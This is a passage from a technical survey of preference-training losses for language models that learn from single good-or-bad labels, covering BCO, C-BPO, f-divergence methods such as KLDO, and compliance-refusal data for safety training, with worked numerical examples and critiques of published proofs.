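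The estimate is noisy, and the win rate varies with the number of samples. In slides for an ICLR workshop, Jindal and colleagues (2026) report a win rate of 65.9 percent with eight random samples per response and 57.0 percent with two.

Estimating z₀ from mismatched responses would require still more sampling, so ELBO-KTO uses the average log ratio of the batch's own responses, which needs no extra sampling. Ethayarajh and colleagues had rejected this option. Removing the reference point lowered the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points in three settings, so it clearly helped, even though it no longer estimates the KL divergence.

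Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, on two datasets derived from preference pairs. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the trained models beat the original 65.9 percent of the time on the smaller dataset and 62.3 percent of the time on UltraFeedback. Removing good responses from the training data lowered the win rate much more than removing bad ones, even after they adjusted the class weights.

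Both win rates compare ELBO-KTO with the model before this training, not with a model trained on pairs. The closest comparison is with LLaDA-1.5, a version of the same model trained on about 350,000 pairs, which beat the original model 57.2 and 60.3 percent of the time on the same two sets of prompts. But those pairs came from a different mix of data, while ELBO-KTO trained on data from the same sources as the test prompts, and Jindal and colleagues caution that the results are not directly comparable.

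## BCO: training the policy as a good-or-bad classifier

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which Jung and colleagues proposed two months after KTO, also trains on single labels, but it starts from DPO rather than from psychology. It treats the policy as a classifier that judges whether a response is good or bad. The classifier's raw output, or *logit*, is the implicit reward r_θ(x,y), and the logistic function σ turns it into a probability that the response is good. Training minimises the usual loss for a two-way classifier, binary cross-entropy:

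L_BCE = −E⁺ log σ( r_θ(x,y) ) − E⁻ log σ( −r_θ(x,y) )

Here E⁺ is the average over the good records and E⁻ is the average over the bad ones, so no record needs a partner. In the earlier two-prompt example, this same loss penalized rewards that ranked both pairs correctly. Jung and colleagues defend the loss by proving that it is always larger than the DPO loss, so reducing it far enough also reduces the DPO loss.

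### The upper bound

Take one pair with implicit rewards r⁺ and r⁻. Since −log σ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), the DPO loss is

log( 1 + e^(−(r⁺ − r⁻)) )

and the classifier's loss on the same two responses is

log( 1 + e^(−r⁺) ) + log( 1 + e^(r⁻) ) = log( 1 + e^(−(r⁺ − r⁻)) + e^(−r⁺) + e^(r⁻) )

The second logarithm contains every term in the first plus two positive ones, so the classifier's loss is larger for every pair and therefore on average. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the classifier's loss splits into one average over good responses and one over bad responses.

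Jung and colleagues call the two extra terms, ε = e^(−r⁺) + e^(r⁻), the error term. The gap between the losses is log( 1 + ε/(1 + e^(−(r⁺ − r⁻))) ), which approaches zero as the rewards for good responses become very high and those for bad responses very low.

Before training, all implicit rewards are zero, the DPO loss is 0.693 and the classifier's loss is 1.386. If training brings the classifier's loss below 0.693, the DPO loss must be lower than when training began. Until then, the bound doesn't guarantee that the DPO loss has fallen, and the two losses can move in opposite directions. Suppose training gives one pair rewards of 3 for the good response and −3 for the bad one, but ranks a second pair wrongly, with −1 for the good response and 1 for the bad one. The classifier's average loss falls slightly, from 1.386 to 1.362, while the average DPO loss rises from 0.693 to 1.065.

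### Shifting the rewards

The classifier so far has its threshold at a reward of zero, which need not lie between the good responses and the bad ones. BCO subtracts a constant δ from every reward. This leaves the DPO loss alone, because δ cancels in the difference, so the proof still holds. The error term becomes

ε = e^(−(r⁺ − δ)) + e^(r⁻ − δ)

The product of these two terms is e^(−(r⁺ − r⁻)) for any δ. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which happens here at δ = (r⁺ + r⁻)/2. Computing this midpoint for each prompt requires pairs, so BCO uses one δ for the whole dataset, midway between the average rewards of the good and bad responses. It keeps a moving average of this value during training.

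Suppose the good responses have rewards of −1 and the bad ones −3, which can easily happen because preference training often makes both kinds less probable. The DPO loss is 0.127. The classifier's loss is 1.362 with δ at 0 and 0.627 with δ at −2, so the shift removes more than half of the gap between the classifier's loss and DPO's. The shift also evens out the updates. With δ at 0, each good response moves up with a weight of 0.731β and each bad one moves down with a weight of only 0.047β. With δ at −2, both weights are 0.269β. DPO's two weights are also always equal. KTO could not make this shift because its reference point is never negative.

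A single δ cannot correct for differences between prompts. In the two-prompt example, the good responses had rewards of 2 and −1, and the bad ones had rewards of 1 and −2. The averages are 0.5 and −0.5, so δ is zero and the shift has no effect.

Even with the best δ, BCO and DPO have different optimal policies when raters disagree. In the earlier case, 60 percent of raters prefer y_a to y_b. The DPO loss is lowest when the reward of y_a is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher than that of y_b. The classifier's loss is lowest when σ(r − δ) equals each response's share of good labels, which puts y_a 0.405 above δ and y_b 0.405 below it, for a difference of 0.811, twice as large as in DPO. With β at 0.1, BCO multiplies the odds of y_a against y_b by about 3,300, compared with 58 for DPO. The same β therefore holds the policy less closely to the reference model in BCO, so BCO and DPO runs that share a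 β are not quite comparable.

### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

The proof takes both averages over the same collection of pairs. Data made by splitting pairs meets this condition automatically, but user feedback generally doesn't. For example, the chatbot that writes well and codes badly might collect 1,000 good labels, 80 percent of them on writing prompts, and 1,000 bad labels, 80 percent of them on coding prompts.

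A classifier can now do well using only the prompt. If it gives every writing response an 80 percent chance of being good and every coding response a 20 percent chance, its average loss per record is 0.500, compared with 0.693 for guessing 50 percent every time. A policy can't copy this exactly, because it can't make every response to a writing prompt more likely. But it can make the kinds of responses in the writing records more likely, good or bad, by making unrated text less likely, and it can make the kinds in the coding records less likely. At the start of training, 200 records raise the probability of the chatbot's code and 800 lower it, each with equal force, even where the good and bad code share most of their features.

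The remedy in the 2024 version of BCO is *importance sampling*, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. Let p⁺(x) and p⁻(x) be the probabilities of prompt x among the good and the bad records, and let ℓ(x,y) be the loss on a bad response. BCO needs the average of ℓ over the prompts of the good records, but its bad responses come with the prompts of the bad records. Multiplying and dividing by p⁻(x) gives

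Σ_x p⁺(x) Σ_y p⁻(y|x) ℓ(x,y) = Σ_x p⁻(x) · ( p⁺(x)/p⁻(x) ) · Σ_y p⁻(y|x) ℓ(x,y)

The right-hand side is an average over the bad records, with each record weighted by w(x) = p⁺(x)/p⁻(x). The full loss is then

L_BCO = −E⁺ log σ( r_θ(x,y) − δ ) − E⁻ w(x) log σ( −(r_θ(x,y) − δ) )

For the chatbot, the weights work out as follows.

| Prompts | Good records | Bad records | Weight on each bad record | Bad records after weighting |
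| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 800 | 200 | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 800 |
| Coding | 200 | 800 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 200 |

After weighting, good and bad records are equally common within each topic, so knowing the topic no longer helps the classifier.

Real prompts don't come with topic labels and rarely repeat word for word, so Jung and colleagues estimate the weight with a second, much smaller classifier. A frozen model with 137 million parameters turns each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Logistic regression on these numbers estimates the probability that the prompt comes from a good record rather than a bad one. If that probability is 80 percent for a writing prompt, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, the weight in the table.

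The odds equal the density ratio only if there are as many good records as bad ones, as the paper's derivation assumes. With 4,000 bad records in the same proportions, there would be 800 good and 800 bad writing records. The classifier's odds for writing would then be 1 instead of 4, and its odds for coding would also be a quarter of what they should be. Multiplying all the odds by the number of bad records divided by the number of good ones restores the correct weights.

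### Where the weight fails

The weight corrects only the mix of prompts. It assumes that, for a given prompt, the good and bad records come from the same distribution of response pairs. If beginners give most of the good labels and professional programmers most of the bad ones, responses to similar coding prompts are judged by different standards, and reweighting the prompts doesn't remove that difference.

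Prompts with only one kind of label cause the most trouble. If no user ever gives the chatbot's code a good label, p⁺(x) is zero for coding prompts, and so is the weight on all 800 bad coding records. BCO then learns nothing from the failures that users complained about most. If a kind of prompt receives only good labels, the good records still push the policy toward their responses, with no bad records to balance them. No choice of weights can help here, because the data for these prompts contain no comparison between good and bad responses.

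Prompts with a less extreme imbalance make the estimate noisy. With weights of 4 and 0.25, the 1,000 bad records give an average about as precise as 308 equally weighted ones. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, an open-source implementation that offers the correction as an option, limits the weights to between 0.5 and 10 by default. In the example, this raises the coding weight from 0.25 to 0.5, so the bad coding records count as 400, compared with 200 good ones. The limit preserves some signal from prompts with only bad labels but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected.

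BCO weights the bad records to match the prompts of the good ones, so the weighted data in the example are 80 percent writing, which the chatbot already does well. Weighting the good records by p⁻(x)/p⁺(x) instead would make the data 80 percent coding. A developer who mainly wants better code might prefer that, although training would then depend heavily on the 200 good coding records.

*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses the same problem differently. It contrasts good and bad responses from different prompts, and gives each contrast more weight the closer the embeddings of the two prompts are. A bad answer about code would then be compared mainly with good answers about code. Other methods make no correction. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), for example, explicitly assumes that the good and bad data share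 one prompt distribution.

### Tests of the shift and the weight

Jung and colleagues first tested the reward shift on split pairs, where prompt mismatch could not affect the results. They fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, then trained each model further with one of the methods. They measured how much this further training improved the win rate, using GPT-4 as the judge.

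Like KTO, the classifier without a shift gained less than DPO on Anthropic-HH. Adding the shift clearly improved the classifier for both models on both datasets. It then outperformed DPO in two of the four cases, StableLM on Anthropic-HH and Mistral on UltraFeedback. The error term also stayed lower during training when the shift was used, as the theory predicts.

The comparison may be unfair to KTO because all the methods used the same learning rate, 1e-6, and KTO needs a higher one than DPO. The comparison between the classifier with and without the shift doesn't have this problem.

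The next experiment varied the *identical prompt ratio*, the share of the training data whose prompts have both a good and a bad response. Jung and colleagues took prompts from two parts of UltraFeedback: ShareGPT, which contains conversations that people had with ChatGPT, and FLAN, a collection of conventional language tasks written as instructions. For prompts with only one response, the response was always good if the prompt came from ShareGPT and always bad if it came from FLAN. With 1,600 records and a ratio of 0.25, for example, ShareGPT would have 700 good and 100 bad records, and FLAN would have the reverse. The correct weights on the bad records would then be 7 for ShareGPT and one seventh for FLAN.

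At that ratio, StableLM did worse on FLAN after training with KTO or unweighted BCO than it had before. This is the failure expected from the chatbot example, in which a model gets worse at the tasks that supply most of the bad labels. With weighted BCO, StableLM still did better than the starting model.

The ShareGPT results fit less well. There the weight helped most when the ratio was high, even though a high ratio means little mismatch and the weights should all be close to 1 at a ratio of 1. Some of this pattern may be noise, because each test used 300 prompts per task, so a win rate could have a standard error of almost 3 points.

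For data closer to real feedback, Jung and colleagues used UltraFeedback's helpfulness scores. They built each dataset from one chatbot's responses, counting a score of 5 as good and anything lower as bad. The mismatch arose by itself, since GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely earned a 5 on FLAN and question-answering tasks but often did on conversational ones. BCO with the weight beat BCO without it in all six comparisons, across three datasets and both models. KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of the three datasets.

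The paper breaks down the result for StableLM trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses. The figures are win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo itself.

| Training loss | Win rate (percent) |
| --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 12.18 |
| With the shift | 13.75 |
| With the prompt weight | 14.84 |
| With both, weight from one logistic regression | 14.60 |
| With both, weight from eight logistic regressions | 16.16 |

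The two corrections contribute roughly independently. The weight's benefit depends largely on how well the small classifier estimates it. Using one regression improves results by less than a point over the shift alone, while averaging eight, trained on different parts of the data, improves them by 2.4 points.

Two variations of the weight suggest that matching the prompts may not be the whole explanation. Weighting the good records instead of the bad ones gave the best result on one dataset but did worse than no weight on another. The other variation weighted the bad records by the entropy of the small classifier's prediction, which is highest for prompts equally likely to come from either group. It beat both KTO and unweighted BCO, even though it would not change the mix of topics in the writing and coding example, because entropy is the same for an 80 percent prediction as for a 20 percent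 one. Entropy is also never above 0.693, so this weight reduces the influence of all the bad records, and that alone may have helped.

These datasets still only simulate user feedback, because an AI model rated every response. Users choose which responses to rate, and their choices can add further mismatches. In the final version of the paper, from 2025, Jung and colleagues extended the tests to four base models and included responses to real users' queries, rated on a five-point scale. They report that BCO performs on par with DPO on paired data. Their new abstract presents the reward shift but no longer mentions the prompt weight, for which the 2024 experiments remain the main evidence.

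### BCO alongside DPO

Other researchers have mostly used BCO on paired data, often as a supplement to DPO. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared ten preference losses on InternVL2-8B, a model that takes images and text. They trained and tested it on M3CoT, a set of reasoning questions about images, and had the model either answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The original model scored 59.3 when answering directly and 57.0 when reasoning first.

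| Training loss | Direct answer | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| BCO | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| DPO and fine-tuning loss | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| BCO and fine-tuning loss | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| DPO, BCO and fine-tuning loss | 77.7 | 79.1 |

BCO beat DPO by 5.7 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, the clearest published advantage of BCO over paired training among these tests. The advantage disappeared when both methods also used a fine-tuning loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred responses. On the group's own dataset of about 3 million pairs, again with the fine-tuning loss, neither method was better on every test. BCO scored 4.5 points higher than DPO on LLaVA-Bench, which tests general questions about images, but 4.6 points lower on MathVision, a mathematics test, where it also scored below the original model.

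Wang and colleagues combined all three losses, reasoning that the model learns which response is better from DPO and how good each response is in absolute terms from BCO. *CoRe* (2026) uses the same combination in a system that rewrites search queries for videos. Early in training with DPO alone, the preferred rewrites became less probable along with the rejected ones, and the combined loss prevented this.

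BCO probably explains only part of this result. Its δ is a moving average of the rewards, so if good and bad rewards fall by the same amount, δ soon falls by that amount too and the BCO loss returns to its old value. BCO therefore resists a joint decline only until δ catches up, while the fine-tuning loss resists it permanently. *CoRe* compares DPO alone with all three losses together, so it cannot separate the effect of BCO from that of the fine-tuning loss.

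### Personalising a model from other people's writing

A user's past writing shows what that user likes, but it contains no worse version of each text to pair it with. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat the user's own texts as good and other users' texts as bad. They aim to train a separate model for each user that learns how that user differs from the others.

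Ordinary BCO handles this data poorly because the bad labels are partly false. A stranger's product review is usually competent, so lowering its probability also lowers the probability of correct grammar, relevant detail and other features that good reviews share. Ma and colleagues call this *preference overlap*. Their method, C-BPO, corrects for it with a technique from *positive-unlabelled learning*, which trains classifiers on positive examples and an unlabelled mix of positives and negatives.

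Suppose a share α of the other users' texts resembles what the target user would write. If ℓ⁻ is the loss for treating a text as bad, then its average over the other users' texts is a mixture:

E_others(ℓ⁻) = α E_target(ℓ⁻) + (1 − α) E_unlike(ℓ⁻)

where "unlike" refers to the texts that really differ from the user's taste. Nobody knows which texts these are, but the equation can be solved for their average loss. With ℓ⁺ as the loss for treating a text as good, C-BPO minimises

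E_target(ℓ⁺) + max( 0, E_others(ℓ⁻) − α E_target(ℓ⁻) ) / (1 − α)

If α is 0.4 and the average of ℓ⁻ is 0.9 on the other users' texts and 1.2 on the target user's, the corrected loss is (0.9 − 0.48)/0.6 = 0.7. The second term lowers the probability of features in the other users' texts, and the subtracted part raises it again for features that the target user shares. A true average of ℓ⁻ can't be negative, but without the maximum with zero, a flexible model could drive the corrected loss below zero and overfit.

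Ma and colleagues estimate α by training a small classifier on embeddings to distinguish the target user's texts from other users' texts. They then divide the classifier's average score on the other users' texts by its average score on held-out texts by the target user. If these averages are 0.24 and 0.8, the estimate of α is 0.3.

C-BPO also changes how training tracks δ. If δ is a plain average over all rewards in a batch, it drifts towards the larger group. With three bad responses at a reward of −1 for every good one at 1, the average is −0.5, while the midpoint between the groups is 0. C-BPO keeps a separate moving average for each group and takes the midpoint of the two, as in BCO's formula for δ.

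Ma and colleagues tested the method on five writing tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures the word overlap between a generated text and the user's own. CoPE is a paired method that generates a worse version of each of the user's texts and then applies DPO.

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
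| Fine-tuning on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CoPE | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

On this measure, KTO and BCO did worse on every task than fine-tuning on the user's texts alone, so the false bad labels did more harm than good. C-BPO did best on all five tasks. It beat CoPE only modestly, and CoPE scored slightly higher on Reddit posts by a related measure, ROUGE-L, but C-BPO does not require generating any worse versions.

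Further tests support the explanation. When the bad records came from the users most similar to the target user, the performance of KTO and BCO dropped more, and C-BPO needed a higher α. BCO also made the other users' texts much less probable than C-BPO did. For users with little history, C-BPO did better with equal numbers of good and bad records than with 1.5 times as many bad records as good ones.

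Different users write about different things, but C-BPO has nothing like BCO's prompt weight to correct for this. The classifier that estimates α can therefore separate users by topic as well as by style, so a low α may partly reflect unusual subjects rather than unusual taste. The method also needs other people's raw texts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is a privacy risk and rules the method out where personal data must stay on the user's device.

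## Losses that estimate an f-divergence between good and bad responses

KTO was derived from a theory of human psychology and BCO from a bound on the DPO loss, but both losses add an average over the good responses to an average over the bad ones. To explain this similarity, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* that minimising such a loss amounts to estimating a divergence between p⁺ and p⁻ using the policy's implicit reward. Different losses estimate different divergences, so new methods can be developed by choosing a divergence and deriving a loss from it.

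### From a divergence to a loss

An *f-divergence* compares two distributions through their density ratio, R = p⁺/p⁻. It takes a convex function f, whose graph never bends downwards, with f(1) = 0, and averages f(R) over the bad responses:

D_f(p⁺ ‖ p⁻) = Σ_y p⁻(y) f( p⁺(y)/p⁻(y) )

The f-divergence is the KL divergence when f(t) = t log t and the *total variation distance* when f(t) = ½|t − 1|. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of responses.

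The formula requires the density ratio of every response, and the data contain only samples. The way around this is the *convex conjugate* of f:

f*(u) = the largest value of ut − f(t) over all t

It follows that f(t) ≥ ut − f*(u) for every t and u. On a graph, ut − f*(u) is the straight line with slope u that touches f from below. Now choose any number T(y) for each response, put u = T(y) and t = p⁺(y)/p⁻(y), multiply by p⁻(y) and add up over the responses:

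D_f(p⁺ ‖ p⁻) ≥ E⁺ T(y) − E⁻ f*( T(y) )

The right-hand side no longer contains the ratio, only an average over good responses and an average over bad ones, so no response needs a partner. The two sides are equal when T = f′(R), where f′ is the slope of f, because each line then touches f at R. The divergence is therefore the largest value the right-hand side can take, and this is called its *variational form*.

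Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with p⁺ = (0.8, 0.2) and p⁻ = (0.4, 0.6). The density ratios R are 2 and 1/3, and the KL divergence is 0.8 log 2 + 0.2 log(1/3) = 0.335. For KL, f*(u) is e^(u−1) and the best T is log R + 1, which is 1.693 for the first response and −0.099 for the second. The average of T over good responses is 1.335, and the average of e^(T−1) over bad ones is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 1. The difference is 0.335, which matches the KL divergence. A less accurate T, with values 1.5 and 0, gives a slightly low estimate of 0.320.

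To turn this into a loss for a policy, Haldar and colleagues compute T from the implicit reward. The reward can be any number, but f* is infinite for some values of T, so they pass the reward through an increasing *link function*, g, which keeps T in the permitted range. The loss is

L = −E⁺ g( r_θ(x,y) ) + E⁻ f*( g(r_θ(x,y)) )

This family of losses is called FDO, for f-divergence optimizer. If the policy could produce the best T, the loss would equal −D_f. Because the data are fixed, training improves the estimate of the divergence without changing the divergence itself.

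*f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists six divergences with their links. In the table below, the ideal reward is the r at which g(r) equals f′(R), and the last column gives each divergence for the two-response example.

| Divergence | f(t) | Link g(r) | Ideal reward | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL | t log t | r | log R + 1 | 0.335 |
| Reverse KL | −log t | −e^(−r) | log R | 0.382 |
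| Jensen–Shannon | t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2) | log 2 − log(1 + e^(−r)) | log R | 0.173 |
| Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 − e^(−r) | ½ log R | 0.176 |
| Pearson χ² | (t − 1)² | r | 2(R − 1) | 0.667 |
| Total variation | ½ abs(t − 1) | ½ σ(r) | +∞ if R > 1, −∞ if R < 1 | 0.400 |

The link for total variation covers only half of T's allowed range, so its loss in the example cannot fall below −0.2, although the divergence is 0.4. This halves the estimate without changing which policy is best.

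### The divergences behind KTO, BCO and DPO

With both weights at 1, adding KTO's average loss on good responses to its average loss on bad ones gives

1 − ( E⁺ σ(r_θ − βz₀) − E⁻ σ(r_θ − βz₀) )

Total variation is the largest value that E⁺h − E⁻h can take when h lies between 0 and 1, and σ always lies in that range. The lowest possible KTO loss is therefore one minus the total variation, or 0.6 in the example. The loss approaches this value as σ goes to 1 for the first response and to 0 for the second. An ideal KTO policy would treat a response with a density ratio of 1.01 the same as one with a ratio of 100, which fits the earlier finding that KTO has no stopping point before the majority's choice.

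BCO without its prompt weight corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to an even mixture of both. The lowest possible BCO loss is log 4 minus twice this divergence. In the example, the divergence is 0.086, so the lowest loss is 1.214. The figure in the table is twice as large because the f used there gives twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

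DPO does not fit the template, because it applies the logistic function to the difference between two rewards. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 2 and 0, and two bad ones have rewards of 1 and −1. Pairing 2 with 1 and 0 with −1 makes both gaps 1 and gives an average DPO loss of 0.313. Pairing 2 with −1 and 0 with 1 makes the gaps 3 and −1 and gives an average loss of 0.681. The rewards are the same in both cases, so any sum of separate averages over good and bad responses would be the same too. In their conference slides, Haldar and colleagues accordingly assign DPO only a "DPO-induced divergence". According to PaperNotes' summary of the paper, *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, the paper's theorem bounds DPO's lowest loss in terms of total variation but does not give a formula for that loss.

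### KLDO

The new method in the 2025 paper is KLDO, the KL-divergence optimizer. It uses a different variational form of the KL divergence, the Donsker–Varadhan form:

L_KLDO = −E⁺ r_θ(x,y) + log E⁻ e^(r_θ(x,y))

In the example, rewards of log 2 and log(1/3) give a loss of −0.335 + log 1 = −0.335. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the loss, because the two terms move by the same amount in opposite directions. The ideal reward is therefore log R plus any constant shared by the whole dataset. The estimate is also tighter than the ordinary one. Rewards of 1.5 and 0 now give 0.328 instead of 0.320.

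*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses the same Donsker–Varadhan form to interpret both RLHF and DPO. In that paper, the form is a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another.

KLDO's second term takes the logarithm of an average, so estimating it from a small batch biases its gradient. KLDO reduces this bias with a moving average over batches. Each update raises every good response with the same weight, whatever its reward, and lowers each bad response with a weight proportional to e^r. A bad response with a reward of 2 therefore counts 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 0. This means that KLDO gives the most weight to good responses mislabeled as bad. KTO instead gives little weight to responses with extreme rewards.

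The policy that KLDO favours is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) ( p⁺(y|x)/p⁻(y|x) )^(1/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives the two responses in the example equal probability and β is 1, the policy produces the first 86 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it multiplies the first response's odds by 6¹⁰, about 60 million.

Haldar and colleagues prefer KL for safety training because it remains sensitive when the two distributions are already far apart, as those of refusals and harmful answers should be. Suppose one response makes up 99 percent of the good records and 1 percent of the bad ones, and a single alternative makes up the rest. If the first response's shares change to 99.9 and 0.1 percent, the KL divergence rises from 4.50 to 6.89, while Jensen–Shannon rises only from 0.637 to 0.685 and total variation from 0.980 to 0.998. According to PaperNotes,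 DPO's divergence flattens out in the same way, and Haldar and colleagues attribute DPO's weak results on safety to this.

This argument has a gap, because a more sensitive divergence need not lead to a different policy. Jensen–Shannon, reverse KL and KLDO all have log R as their ideal reward, up to a constant. If training reached this ideal reward, BCO and KLDO would produce the same policy. Any advantage of KLDO must come from how training proceeds with limited data and time.

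### Compliance–refusal data in safety training

For safety, Haldar and colleagues recommend *compliance–refusal data*, a kind of paired data in which each prompt has one response that complies and one that refuses. The good response is the compliant one if the prompt is harmless and the refusal if it is harmful. In ordinary preference data, both responses to a harmful prompt may comply, and the preferred one may just be less harmful.

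The difference affects the density ratios. Suppose refusals make up 95 percent of the good responses to a harmful prompt and 5 percent of the bad ones. If the reference model refuses half the time and β is 1, KLDO's favoured policy refuses 99.7 percent of the time. If the shares are instead 60 and 40 percent, as they might be in preference data, it refuses only 69 percent of the time.

A model must in effect classify prompts as harmful or harmless to behave differently on them. Earlier researchers noticed that the two kinds of prompt form separate clusters in the internal representations of safety-trained models, and Haldar and colleagues present this clustering as a consequence of divergence estimation. They prove that an ideally trained policy assigns the right safety label with probability above one half, and that this probability is at least as high with compliance–refusal data as with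 preference data. They measure the separation with the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when the two clusters coincide and grows as their overlap shrinks.

The experiments covered five models of up to about 7 billion parameters. PaperNotes gives these results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attack columns show the percentage of attempts that obtained a harmful answer. AdvBench and SALAD are collections of harmful requests, and ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises toxic statements.

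| Training loss | Separation | AdvBench attacks | SALAD attacks | ToxiGen accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 4.10 | 4.62 | 59.13 | 45.91 |
| KTO | 4.25 | 0.96 | 56.90 | 53.48 |
| BCO | 11.77 | 0.58 | 45.42 | 53.83 |
| KLDO | 9.19 | 0.19 | 49.78 | 56.97 |

Across the five models, KLDO had an average rank of 1.4 among the four methods, BCO 1.6 and DPO 3.8. KLDO also showed no loss of helpfulness on two general benchmarks. These results are fairly strong evidence against DPO but weak evidence for KL over Jensen–Shannon, since BCO separated the prompts more in this model and resisted SALAD attacks better. The AdvBench percentages are consistent with one of 520 requests succeeding against KLDO and three against BCO.

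The choice of data had a larger effect than the choice between those two losses. Training Qwen with KLDO on preference data instead of compliance–refusal data reduced its separation from 9.19 to 3.34 and its combined robustness score from 92.0 to 60.8. For a Llama 3.2 model, the same change reduced the robustness score from 95.0 to 31.1.

Separation correlated at −0.82 with the success of SALAD attacks, so low separation is a useful warning sign. The correlation does not show whether separation itself protects a model or whether stronger safety training produces both the separation and the resistance to attacks.

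### Whether a policy can reach the optimum

The variational form allows T to be any function of the prompt and response. An implicit reward is more constrained because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the reward's level for each prompt. The theorem's ideal reward usually has a different level.

In the earlier two-response example, β is 1 and the reference model gives each response a probability of one half. For the Jensen–Shannon loss, the ideal rewards are log 2 and log(1/3). No policy can have these rewards, because its probabilities would be 1 and 0.167, which add up to 1.167. Subtracting log 1.167 = 0.154 from both rewards makes the probabilities add up to 1, and both KLDO's free constant and BCO's δ allow this shift. KLDO then reaches its ideal loss of −0.335 with probabilities of 0.857 and 0.143.

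A single constant cannot do this for every prompt. If we add a second prompt that is equally common and has the same p⁺ and p⁻, but for which the reference model's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, its ideal rewards give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. These add up to 0.5, so the rewards need a shift in the other direction. The theorem's formula, normalised for each prompt, gives the first response a probability of 0.857 for the first prompt and 0.400 for the second, with a KLDO loss of −0.248. The best possible policy gives it probabilities of 0.844 and 0.263, with a loss of −0.275. The formula therefore does not give the best policy, and no policy achieves the ideal loss of −0.335.

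The proof in *f-GRPO and Beyond* does not address this difficulty. Haldar and colleagues first set g(r_θ) equal to f′(R), which fixes the reward exactly. They then write the policy as proportional to π_ref e^(r/β). Converting this to probabilities requires dividing by Z(x), which subtracts β log Z(x) from every reward for that prompt, so the first equation no longer holds. The 2025 formula, as PaperNotes reports it, contains the same division. The subtraction would be harmless in DPO, where the loss depends only on the difference between rewards for the same prompt, but these losses also depend on the rewards' absolute level.

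Haldar and colleagues also claim *alignment consistency*: the ideal policy favours responses more strongly the higher their density ratio. This can fail as well. With β at 1, the best reachable KLDO policy satisfies

π_θ/π_ref = p⁺ / ( p⁻/S + λ_x π_ref )

where S is the average of e^r over all bad records and λ_x is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Unless λ_x is zero, the result depends on the reference model as well as on the density ratio. Suppose one prompt in a large dataset has three possible responses, with p⁺ = (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), p⁻ = (0.05, 0.3, 0.65) and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and that S is 1. The first response has the highest density ratio, 2 against 1.67 for the second. Yet the best policy multiplies the first response's probability by 1.20 and the second's by 1.63, because the reference model already produces the first so often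 that there is little room to raise it.

The theorem does hold exactly in one natural case, where β is 1 and the reference model's responses have the distribution p⁻. The log R rewards then already satisfy the condition for every prompt, and the ideal policy is p⁺. In general, the negative of the loss is only a lower bound on the divergence. This may matter little for short training runs, which stop far from any optimum, since each update still moves the policy in a sensible direction.

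Prompt mismatch makes the problem worse. If good and bad labels come from different prompts, the density ratio of a whole record includes p⁺(x)/p⁻(x). In the earlier chatbot example, this factor was 4 for writing and 0.25 for coding. It would raise the ideal reward of every writing response by 1.39 and lower that of every coding response by the same amount, and a policy cannot make such shifts. Haldar and colleagues avoid the issue by taking p⁺ and p⁻ from the same set of pairs. Their comparisons with DPO also need pairs, so neither the theory nor these experiments cover feedback with mismatched prompts.

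### Good and bad groups made from rewards

In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often score responses without human labels. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method mentioned earlier, generates a group of responses to each prompt. It computes each response's *advantage*, a_i, by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the advantage is 1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each incorrect one.

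In f-GRPO, Haldar and colleagues treat the above-average responses as good and the below-average ones as bad, and then apply an f-divergence loss:

L = −E Σ_i a_i ( (1 + 1/β)/G ) ψ_i

Here G is the size of the group, and ψ_i is w_i⁺ g(r_θ) for an above-average response and w_i⁻ f*(g(r_θ)) for a below-average one. The weight w⁺ increases with the reward and w⁻ decreases with it, and both correct for how often the policy generates each response. All the responses in a group share a prompt, so prompt mismatch cannot arise. But the method needs several responses per prompt, which makes it more like paired training than learning from single labels.

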